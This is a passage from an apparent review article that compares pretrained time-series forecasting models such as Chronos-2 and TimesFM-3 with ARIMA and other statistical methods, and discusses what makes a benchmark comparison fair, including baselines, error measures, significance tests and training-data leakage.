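| Seasonal naive | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Naive | −16.7 | −45.4 | 0.5 |

Chronos-2's point errors were 27 per cent lower than ARIMA's and 23 per cent lower than those of an ensemble of several statistical methods. Chronos-Bolt, an older model, was 12 per cent better than the ensemble.

Part of Chronos-2's lead came from information that the ARIMA models were not given. On the 42 tasks with outside variables that change over time, its quantile skill was 47.0 with those variables and 40.9 without them. The setup also put ARIMA at a disadvantage on high-frequency data. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave the statistical methods only the latest 1,000 observations and allowed seasonal cycles of at most 200 steps. A day of five-minute data has 288 steps, so ARIMA could not model the daily cycle on the 13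 tasks with data every one or five minutes. On four tasks, ARIMA ran out of time and was given the seasonal naive score instead.

The leaders have changed since. Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and a third benchmark, TIME. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also ranks it first on fev-bench, followed by two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0. TabPFN-3.5 came sixth of 29, although it is a general model for tabular data with no special training on time series. Meyer and colleagues put their own model, t0-beta, third on fev-bench with a skill of 46.7, 2.0 points behind the leader. The best quantile errors are thus about 35 per cent below ARIMA's. On GIFT-Eval, t0-beta's point error was 31 per cent below that of the seasonal naive forecast. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three zero-shot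 models all had a lower quantile loss than every statistical and neural baseline on the same benchmark.

The top models perform similarly. *TiRex-2* (2026) reports that TiRex-2 and Chronos-2, compared head to head on fev-bench, each won about half the tasks. *Toto 2.0* (2026) describes a family of five models, from 4 million to 2.5 billion weights, whose accuracy improved steadily with size. In other families, larger versions were sometimes worse than smaller ones.

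Further training on the forecaster's own data can help too. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) found that it consistently improved accuracy. Jerome and Simon found that it reduced accuracy on many datasets, especially those with short series. The amount of data available for the extra training probably explains some of the difference.

### Frequency, length and horizon

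Only 17 of the 100 fev-bench tasks use monthly, quarterly or yearly data, the kind on which ARIMA's reputation is based. When Shchur and colleagues weighted each frequency group equally, the statistical ensemble's quantile skill rose from 20.7 to 23.2 and Chronos-2's fell from 47.3 to 44.1. Chronos-2's advantage over the ensemble shrank from 34 to 27 per cent. The advantage is still large, but the drop suggests that pretrained models gain most on hourly and faster data.

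Ebrahim and colleagues tested how the length of each series' history affects forecasts, using 1,000 monthly M4 series. They forecast the official 18-month test period several times, using either only the most recent part of each history or all of it. The figures are mean absolute scaled errors (MASE).

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
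| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Combination of three statistical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With two years of data, ARIMA's error was 12 per cent higher than TimesFM-3's. With the full history, typically over 23 years, the difference was 1 per cent. The statistical combination matched the pretrained models with four years of data.

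On the same series, Smyl's 2018 entry was still slightly ahead of every pretrained model. Its OWA was 0.848, against 0.855 for TiRex, 0.862 for TimesFM-3 and 0.891 for ARIMA. The 2018 runner-up scored 0.831. Both entries were trained on the M4 collection itself, and such training probably still has some value when the forecaster has thousands of series of the same kind.

Pretrained models do less well at long horizons. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides the GIFT-Eval series into eight groups and compares models' errors with those of the seasonal naive forecast. At short horizons, TimesFM-3's errors were 30 to 49 per cent lower than the naive forecast's in every group, and Toto 2.0 did almost as well. At long horizons, Toto 2.0's errors were higher than the naive forecast's in two groups, by 2 per cent in one and 30 per cent in the other.

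### Where ARIMA still keeps up

Ebrahim and colleagues simulated their series from known processes, so they could compare the models by type of series. Across 36 combinations of process and length, TimesFM-3 was significantly better than automatic ARIMA in 11 and significantly worse in 9, and the other 16 showed no clear difference. ARIMA's wins came mainly on the longer seasonal series. On seasonal ARIMA data, each doubling of the history shifted the ratio of the two models' errors by about 18 per cent in ARIMA's favour.

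GARCH volatility made no difference to point forecasts, and TimesFM-3 and ARIMA were about equally accurate on autoregressive series with GARCH shocks, however persistent the variance was. Outliers in the history hurt ARIMA more than TimesFM-3. On seasonal ARIMA data, they shifted relative accuracy about 14 per cent in TimesFM-3's favour, though ARIMA was usually still more accurate.

After a structural break, TimesFM-3's point forecasts were slightly better than those of the statistical methods, and its prediction intervals were much better. The level of these series jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70 per cent of the way through the history. The jump inflated the statistical methods' variance estimates, so their 80 per cent intervals contained 97 per cent or more of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83 to 89 per cent.

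TimesFM-3's average error was never more than 31 per cent above that of the best method in the same case, while automatic ARIMA's was 122 per cent above it on seasonal data with two years of history. The other pretrained models did no better than ARIMA in their worst cases, where TiRex's error was 124 per cent above the best method's and Chronos-2's was 175 per cent above it.

Pretrained models can also fail on trends. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated growth that levels off near 200 and requested 48-step forecasts starting after the series had flattened. By the last step, the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3 and 146 for Chronos-2. Over all 48 steps, MASE was 8.4 for TimesFM-3 and 5.3 for Chronos-2, compared with 2.5 for ARIMA and 1.1 for repeating the last value. The cause is unknown. When these series were excluded, TimesFM-3's worst-case error was still smaller than ARIMA's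 up to 24 steps ahead, but larger from step 25 to step 48.

Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 real monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period later than any data TimesFM-3 is known to have trained on. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540, followed by TiRex and the statistical combination at 0.556 and TimesFM-3 at 0.607, but these differences were not significant. The median MASE was 0.411 for ARIMA and 0.426 for TimesFM-3. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average, including short-term interest rates, where it forecast that the cuts of 2024 would continue much further than they did.

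A forecast can also score well and still be useless. In simulated demand for a product that sold in only three periods out of ten, TimesFM-3's MASE was at least 20 per cent lower than that of any general statistical method. But forecasting zero sales every time gave an even lower MASE, and a shop that followed either forecast would keep running out of stock. TimesFM-3's quantiles were more useful, though no better than those of the product's own past sales.

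### Computing cost

Most neural network researchers stayed out of M3 because of the computation required, but a trained network now takes less computing time to run than an automatic ARIMA search. On seasonal series of 96 observations, Ebrahim and colleagues measured about 2.4 seconds per series for automatic ARIMA on one processor core. TimesFM-3 took 0.025 seconds on a consumer graphics card and 0.047 seconds on an ordinary processor with 12 threads. Even if all 12 threads were fully busy, TimesFM-3 used only about a quarter of ARIMA's processor time.

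Most of ARIMA's running time is spent searching through possible models. An analyst who already knows the right order can fit it far faster, and exponential smoothing, which also searched automatically, took 0.107 seconds. Training a network from scratch on each dataset still takes the longest. The best such network on fev-bench took a median of 829 seconds per 100 series, compared with 20 for ARIMA and 0.8 for Chronos-2, although Chronos-2 ran on a graphics card and the other two on ordinary processors. None of these times includes pretraining, which the developer does once.

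Storage and licences can matter more than speed. An ARIMA model stores a handful of numbers per series, while TimesFM-3 occupies about 1.3 gigabytes of memory. Google released the TimesFM-3 weights for non-commercial use only, so a business needs a separate licence to use them. The weights of TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 are free for commercial use.

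## What counts as a fair comparison

Many results in the earlier sections depended on details of the test, such as how well the researchers built the ARIMA model or which months they forecast. Statisticians and neural network researchers began arguing about these details in the early 1990s, and most of these disputes have returned with today's much larger networks.

### Weak rivals and badly built networks

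In *Neural networks*, Chatfield (1993) asked whether networks were a forecasting breakthrough or a passing fad. *Artificial neural network models for forecasting and decision making* (1994), a review, describes the same division between researchers who wanted networks to replace statistical models and those who worried that networks were oversold.

Faraway and Chatfield later listed the statisticians' main complaints. Some studies never compared the network with a statistical method, and others made the comparison badly. Some did not test on genuinely new data, and many gave too little detail for a reader to judge the result.

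One example is a 1996 study by Park and colleagues, in which a network forecast sunspots better than an autoregression with two lags. That autoregression came from the 1970 edition of Box and Jenkins's textbook. By 1994 the textbook described it as almost certainly inadequate for sunspots. An autoregression reaching back nine years would have been a stronger benchmark.

Chatfield also argued in 1995 that researchers are more likely to publish results that favour a new method. In *Advances in forecasting with artificial neural networks*, Kourentzes and Crone found that networks won in 70 per cent of the papers they reviewed. Selective publication could produce that figure even if networks and ARIMA models each won half of all comparisons, as long as researchers published every network win but only three in seven of the losses. This doesn't prove that researchers withheld results.

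Network researchers replied that a poor result often reflects a badly built network. Faraway and Chatfield expected this objection to their own study because they had not tried shortcut connections, extra hidden layers or feedback. They answered that even without these features, there were more than enough choices to get wrong when fitting a network to a series as short as the airline data.

The reply has some support. Of the 126 papers that Kourentzes and Crone reviewed, only ten reported training a network from several random starts, and only one of those used more than 30. A network trained once may have had a lucky start as easily as an unlucky one, so relying on a single run weakens the favourable results too. Poor documentation makes it hard to tell which happened, as Zhao found when trying to reproduce the size of Hill and colleagues' gains.

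### Adya and Collopy's count

In their 1998 review of 48 studies of business forecasting and prediction, Monica Adya and Fred Collopy tried to take both complaints into account. They counted a study as properly validated if it compared the neural network with well-accepted methods, on new data, with a reasonable number of forecasts. They counted it as properly implemented if the network had trained adequately, gave stable results and generalised to new data.

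Of the 48 studies, 27 were properly validated, and 11 of those were also properly implemented. Only 3 of the 11 forecast time series. According to the review's abstract, 18 of 22 informative studies favoured networks, but its table gives 19. The table's figures break down as follows:

| Properly validated studies | Favoured networks | Unfavourable or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Network properly implemented | 8 | 3 |
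| Problems with the network | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 8 |

Adya and Collopy reached 22 studies by keeping the 11 in which a flawed network won and leaving out the five in which a flawed network lost or had mixed results. They reasoned that mistakes in building a network should make its forecasts worse, so a win despite mistakes is still evidence for networks, while a loss may be due to the mistakes.

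Leaving out a flawed study only when the network loses is reasonable for a single study, but it biases the count. Suppose the two methods are equally good and each has an even chance of winning any comparison. The 11 well-implemented studies then produce 5.5 network wins on average, and the 16 flawed ones produce 8 wins and 8 losses. Dropping those 8 losses leaves 13.5 wins in 19 studies, or 71 per cent. Some mistakes also help the network. For example, if its accuracy varies from run to run, a researcher who reports only one run may have reported a good one.

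Networks did better in 19 of the 27 validated studies, which is 70 per cent instead of 86. If every study were an independent coin toss, networks would do at least this well about 3 per cent of the time. They did better in 8 of the 11 well-implemented studies, and the chance of a result at least that good is 11 per cent. The review is therefore moderate evidence that networks were useful for business prediction in general, but with three time-series studies, it can't show much about how they compare with ARIMA.

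Kourentzes and Crone applied a similar filter to their own collection. They kept 14 papers that had a valid design and used either more than ten series or several test periods. Networks won in nine of them. Two of the nine are Hill and colleagues' 1996 study and its follow-up on some of the same series. A third is Zhang and Qi's, in which the ARIMA models were weak.

### One test period or many

The forecast origin is the last observation that a forecast may use. In a fixed-origin test, the forecaster might fit the models to ten years of monthly data and forecast the eleventh year once. A rolling-origin test moves the origin forward, usually one period at a time, makes new forecasts from each point and averages the errors. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that the forecaster can save computation by keeping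 the fitted weights and updating only the inputs at each step.

A test from a single forecast origin can easily favour the wrong model. On the airline data, starting the test six months earlier put ARIMA ahead of every network. If the better of two models has the lower error from 60 per cent of origins, a test from one origin picks the worse model 40 per cent of the time. Counting wins over 25 independent origins reduces this to 15 per cent, and over 101 origins to 2 per cent.

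Forecasts from neighbouring origins are far from independent. Two year-long forecasts made a month apart cover 11 of the same months, so 25 monthly origins provide much less information than 25 separate years. Testing on many series also helps, unless they all rise and fall together. Only three of the papers in Kourentzes and Crone's review clearly used rolling origins, and more than 70 per cent used fewer than five series.

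### Tuning and data preparation

Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time on it. *Position* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Tuning DLinear, a linear model for long-range forecasts, cut its mean squared error on weather data 96 steps ahead from 0.198 with standard settings to 0.168. A new network with an error of 0.180 would look 9 per cent better than the untuned model but 7 per cent worse than the tuned one.

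Choosing the network by its test error has a similar effect. If a researcher tries 20 equally accurate networks, and chance makes their measured test errors vary with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the best of the 20 will on average look 9 per cent more accurate than it is. To avoid this, the researcher needs to choose the network using a separate validation set. In 29 per cent of the papers that Kourentzes and Crone reviewed, the authors did not explain how they had divided their data.

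Data preparation can also reverse a ranking. Faraway and Chatfield's ARIMA model had a squared error of 0.39 on the airline data for 1960 when they took logarithms first, and 0.52 when they did not. Their network with 41 weights had an error of 0.51 on the raw data, which narrowly beats ARIMA fitted to the raw data but clearly loses to ARIMA fitted to logarithms.

Whether a fair comparison gives both methods identical data depends on the question. Identical data isolates the effect of the model. A forecaster choosing between complete procedures should instead prepare the data for each method as a competent user would, which for this ARIMA model means taking logarithms.

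### Error measures and horizons

Kourentzes and Crone counted 192 error measures in the papers they reviewed, and about half the papers used only one. Percentage errors can favour forecasts that are too low. Suppose monthly sales are equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. Always forecasting 100 gives an average error of 33 units and a MAPE of 44 per cent. Always forecasting 50 gives an average error of 50 units but a MAPE of 39 per cent. MASE divides both averages by the same number, so it ranks the forecast of 100 first.

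A forecast of positive sales can be at most 100 per cent too low, but it can be too high by any percentage. A model that tends to forecast low can therefore rank better than another on MAPE but worse on MASE.

Ranking methods by squared error can also give a different order from ranking them by absolute error, because the mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) gives results for three unnamed methods from 2025 on temperature data from electrical transformers. On one dataset, one method had the lowest mean squared error at all four horizons and another had the lowest mean absolute error at all four, so either could be called the best.

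MASE can fail to distinguish between models on data with many zeros. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested four sizes of Chronos on daily rainfall at American weather stations, where about 73 per cent of days were dry. The median forecast was zero on most days, whatever the size of the model. The smallest model had the same MASE as each larger one on at least 97 per cent of the test windows. The models did differ in how much probability they gave to the actual outcomes, which MASE does not measure.

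Even a sound measure may not match the forecaster's purpose. De la Maza and Yuret (1995), in *Neural network applications*, objected that financial networks learned to minimise squared error although their users wanted high returns relative to risk. Training on one objective and scoring on another can put a method at a disadvantage, so a fair test should use the same objective for both methods where possible.

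The forecast horizon can also change which method wins. On the airline data, the network with six weights beat ARIMA when both forecast all of 1960 at once but lost when they forecast one month at a time, so a paper that reported only one horizon could have favored either method.

### Leaving out the naive forecast

Only five of the papers that Kourentzes and Crone reviewed compared the neural network with a random walk. Without that comparison, a method can beat every other method tested and still be less accurate than repeating the last value.

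A fair comparison includes a simple baseline. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared five Transformers on several benchmarks, including daily exchange rates. At a horizon of 96 days, the best of them, FEDformer, had a mean squared error of 0.148, 25 per cent lower than the 0.197 of an earlier one, Autoformer. Repeating the last exchange rate gave an error of 0.081, 45 per cent below FEDformer's. *Two Steps Forward and One Behind* (2023) also concludes that tests of new models always need a simple baseline.

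The naive forecast has to suit the data. On hourly electricity consumption, repeating the last value gave an error eight times as large as FEDformer's, so a seasonal naive forecast would be a harder test there.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

A lower average error may be due to chance. In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published what became the standard test for this. The forecaster first chooses a measure of loss, such as the squared error, and calculates the difference in loss between the two methods for every forecast:

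$$d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t})$$

Both methods tend to have large errors in the same difficult months, and taking differences removes much of this shared variation. If the methods are equally accurate, the differences should average zero. For *n* forecasts made *h* periods ahead, the test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\big(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\big)/n}}$$

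Here γ̂₀ is the variance of the differences and γ̂ₖ is the covariance between differences *k* periods apart. In large samples, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

Suppose ARIMA's squared error is 0.2 higher than a network's on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 100 one-step forecasts, the standard error is 0.15 and the test statistic is 1.33, which is not significant. With 400 forecasts, the standard error falls to 0.075 and the test statistic rises to 2.67, which is significant.

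The covariances matter for longer horizons because an unexpected event affects several overlapping forecasts. If the 400 forecasts were two steps ahead and neighbouring differences had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average would double. The statistic would fall to 1.89, so a researcher who ignored the overlap would wrongly report the network's lead as significant.

In small samples the test finds differences too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold published a correction in 1997 that multiplies the statistic by

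$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

With 24 forecasts made 12 months ahead, this roughly halves it. The corrected test also uses the somewhat wider limits of the *t* distribution.

The test doesn't correct for choosing the best of many networks on the test data. Its usual large-sample results can also fail when one model contains the other as a special case, as a network with shortcut connections contains a linear autoregression. If the hidden units add nothing, the two sets of forecasts become almost identical as the sample grows, and the standard error shrinks along with the difference. A nonsignificant result also doesn't show that the methods are equally accurate, as Kuan and Liu's exchange-rate tests illustrated.

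### Linear models against Transformers

Zeng and colleagues mainly criticized how researchers had tested Transformers on long-horizon forecasts. The Transformers in recent papers mostly forecast all future periods at once, while the methods they were compared with forecast one step and fed the result back in to forecast the next. Zeng and colleagues suspected that this difference, rather than the Transformer itself, explained much of the improvement.

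To test this, they built linear models that also forecast every period at once. For a window of *L* past values **x** and a horizon of *T* periods, the basic model is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W\mathbf{x}$$

where *W* is a table of *T* × *L* weights. With 336 past values and 96 future ones, it has 32,256 weights and no hidden units. A version called NLinear subtracts the last value from the window and adds it back to the forecasts, which has much the same purpose as differencing. DLinear separates the window into a moving average and a remainder and fits a linear model to each.

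On nine datasets, the linear models beat the Transformers almost everywhere, often by 20 to 50 per cent. These are mean squared errors for the shortest horizon, which is 24 weeks for influenza and 96 steps for the rest:

| Dataset | DLinear | FEDformer | Informer | Last value repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
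| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| Influenza | 2.215 | 3.228 | 5.764 | 6.587 |

Informer, which won a best-paper award at a leading AI conference in 2021, forecast two of these five datasets less accurately than a method that repeats the last value.

Zeng and colleagues suggested that Transformers lose information about order. Self-attention, the central operation in a Transformer, compares all the inputs with one another but by itself ignores their order, so the network has to receive each value's position separately. Most of the Transformers also did not improve when given a longer history.

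Those particular networks did worse than the linear models, but this doesn't show that ARIMA would have beaten them. The linear models share their weights across all the series in a dataset, like Montero-Manso and Hyndman's global autoregression. An ARIMA model fitted to each series separately could have done better or worse.

PatchTST, a Transformer from 2023, was the most effective reply. It processes values in patches, as the later TimesFM-3 does, and treats each series separately. According to Brigato and colleagues, it beat all earlier Transformers, though DLinear still occasionally beat it. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) describes another reply, that Transformers have an advantage when outside variables or links between series matter. It also reports that FITS, a linear model with about 10,000 to 50,000 weights, later matched PatchTST on the standard benchmarks.

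*Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that linear models generally struggle with signals that don't repeat and with groups of series that have different cycle lengths. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) attributes some of the Transformers' poor results to limits on what they can represent. But its theoretical analysis is of linear autoregressive processes, for which a linear forecaster already has the correct form, so its conclusions may not hold for nonlinear series.

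The two sides also disagree about the length of the input window. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) notes that most methods are compared using 96 past values. Zeng and colleagues had reported that linear models need at least 336, so giving every model the same window of 96 may put linear models at a disadvantage. Tuning the window separately for each method on validation data avoids favouring either side.

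All these Transformers were trained on one dataset at a time. The pretrained models that lead current benchmarks are also mostly Transformers, but the 2022 result doesn't show that a linear model would outperform them.

### Small leads on long-horizon benchmarks

The papers that introduced later models reported high win rates. By mean squared error, PatchTST won 87.5 per cent of its comparisons, TimeMixer up to 93.8 per cent and TimeXer 85.7 per cent. The iTransformer model won 33.3 per cent, but this rose to 71.4 per cent when its developers averaged results across horizons and merged four similar datasets into one.

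Brigato and colleagues tuned five models on 14 datasets, training more than 3,500 networks, and found no consistent winner. iTransformer had an average error of 0.57, while DLinear, PatchTST and TimeXer had average errors between 0.71 and 0.80. Almost all of iTransformer's lead came from one dataset of brain signals. Without that dataset, these four models had average errors between 0.48 and 0.51.

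For six of the datasets, they also left out one of the four forecast horizons at a time. The table gives the average squared error on the remaining three.

| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 |
| 192 steps | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 |
| 336 steps | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 steps | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 |

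Three different models come first across the four averages, and DLinear moves from last place to first when the 336-step forecasts are left out. One bad fit at 336 steps could explain that jump. The averages imply that DLinear's error was about 0.68 at 336 steps and 0.47 at 720, although errors normally grow with the horizon, as they do for the other three models. The changes among those three are tiny, and a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 is little reason to prefer one to another.

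Brigato and colleagues combined ideas from PatchTST and iTransformer in a model called iPatch to show how easily a new winner can appear. iPatch had the best average rank of the six models. They then applied a Friedman test, which checks whether methods' ranks across datasets differ by more than chance would explain. The *p*-value was 0.95, so the ranks gave no evidence of a real difference between the models.

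A sign test counts how many datasets each of two methods wins. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, which Brigato and colleagues report as significant, with a *p*-value of 0.05. But six models form 15 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, we would still expect about one pair to have a score this uneven. iPatch and iTransformer were an obvious pair to compare, since iPatch is an upgrade of iTransformer, but the evidence is weak.

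*There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), the longer version of the study, covers eight models and about 5,000 trained networks and reaches the same conclusion. The choice of datasets can matter just as much in other collections. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Roque and colleagues in which carefully choosing four test datasets could make 46 per cent of the models look best.

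Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto go further and question the value of ranking models by average error. They ask what has improved when a model lowers the squared error by 0.003. They want researchers to also report whether forecasts preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and whether they lead to better decisions. This would help a user with a specific purpose, such as planning electricity supply. It would also give researchers more measures to choose from, so they would need to name the main one before running the test.

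### Test data in the pretraining collection

A pretrained model may already have learned from the series that researchers use to test it. Meyer and colleagues call this direct leakage. They traced the data behind 22 published models and found 401 datasets. Only 6 per cent of these had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a collection of Australian electricity demand that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used as unseen test data.

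Overlaps are hard to find because repositories rename and rescale their data. One collection contains the Australian series under another name, with every value divided by 1,000. Two other datasets share a name and a cited source, but one contains Uber trips and the other contains Lyft trips.

Leakage can also be indirect. A model trained on German share prices through the crash of March 2020 has information about American share prices in the same month, even if its training data didn't include them. An ARIMA model fitted only to earlier American prices has no such information, so comparing the two models on American prices from that month would be unfair.

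It is uncertain how much a model gains from training on data related to the test set. According to Yang and colleagues, GIFT-Eval's developers retrained the model Moirai without data related to their benchmark, and the original version scored better on most of the affected datasets. Meyer and colleagues trained a small Transformer with and without correlated series from the test period, and the error changed by about 12 per cent on average.

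Yang and colleagues found a smaller effect in the most direct check so far. Chronos's training data includes only some of the rain gauges in an American network. The researchers matched 299 test windows from the included gauges to the training files value by value and compared them with 300 windows from the excluded gauges over the same years. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on, whose rainfall seems to have been harder to predict. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that any advantage from training on a gauge was at most 5.2 per cent, or 5.7 per cent when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms.

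In a second experiment, the researchers inserted copies of chosen windows into the training data and continued training six models. Most of the models had to train on a window between 8 and 80 times before they forecast it measurably better, and Moirai showed no effect even after 320 times. Chronos's original training probably included each day of the rainfall records only about once, which would explain the small effect.

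This is good evidence that one appearance in a huge training collection need not help much. But rainfall is irregular, the finding covers only one family of models, and the comparison group also had indirect leakage from neighbouring gauges and weather data. A developer who trains repeatedly on a small collection could gain far more.

Testing on data recorded after a model's release rules out both kinds of leakage, but new data may be easier or harder to forecast than old data. At stations of the same kind, rainfall from June 2024 onwards was easier for Chronos to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, and the difference was about twice that between the two groups of gauges. A change in one model's accuracy over time is therefore a poor measure of leakage. Comparing pretrained models with ARIMA on the same new months avoids this problem. The M6 competition worked this way, with entrants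 forecasting financial assets before the outcomes existed.
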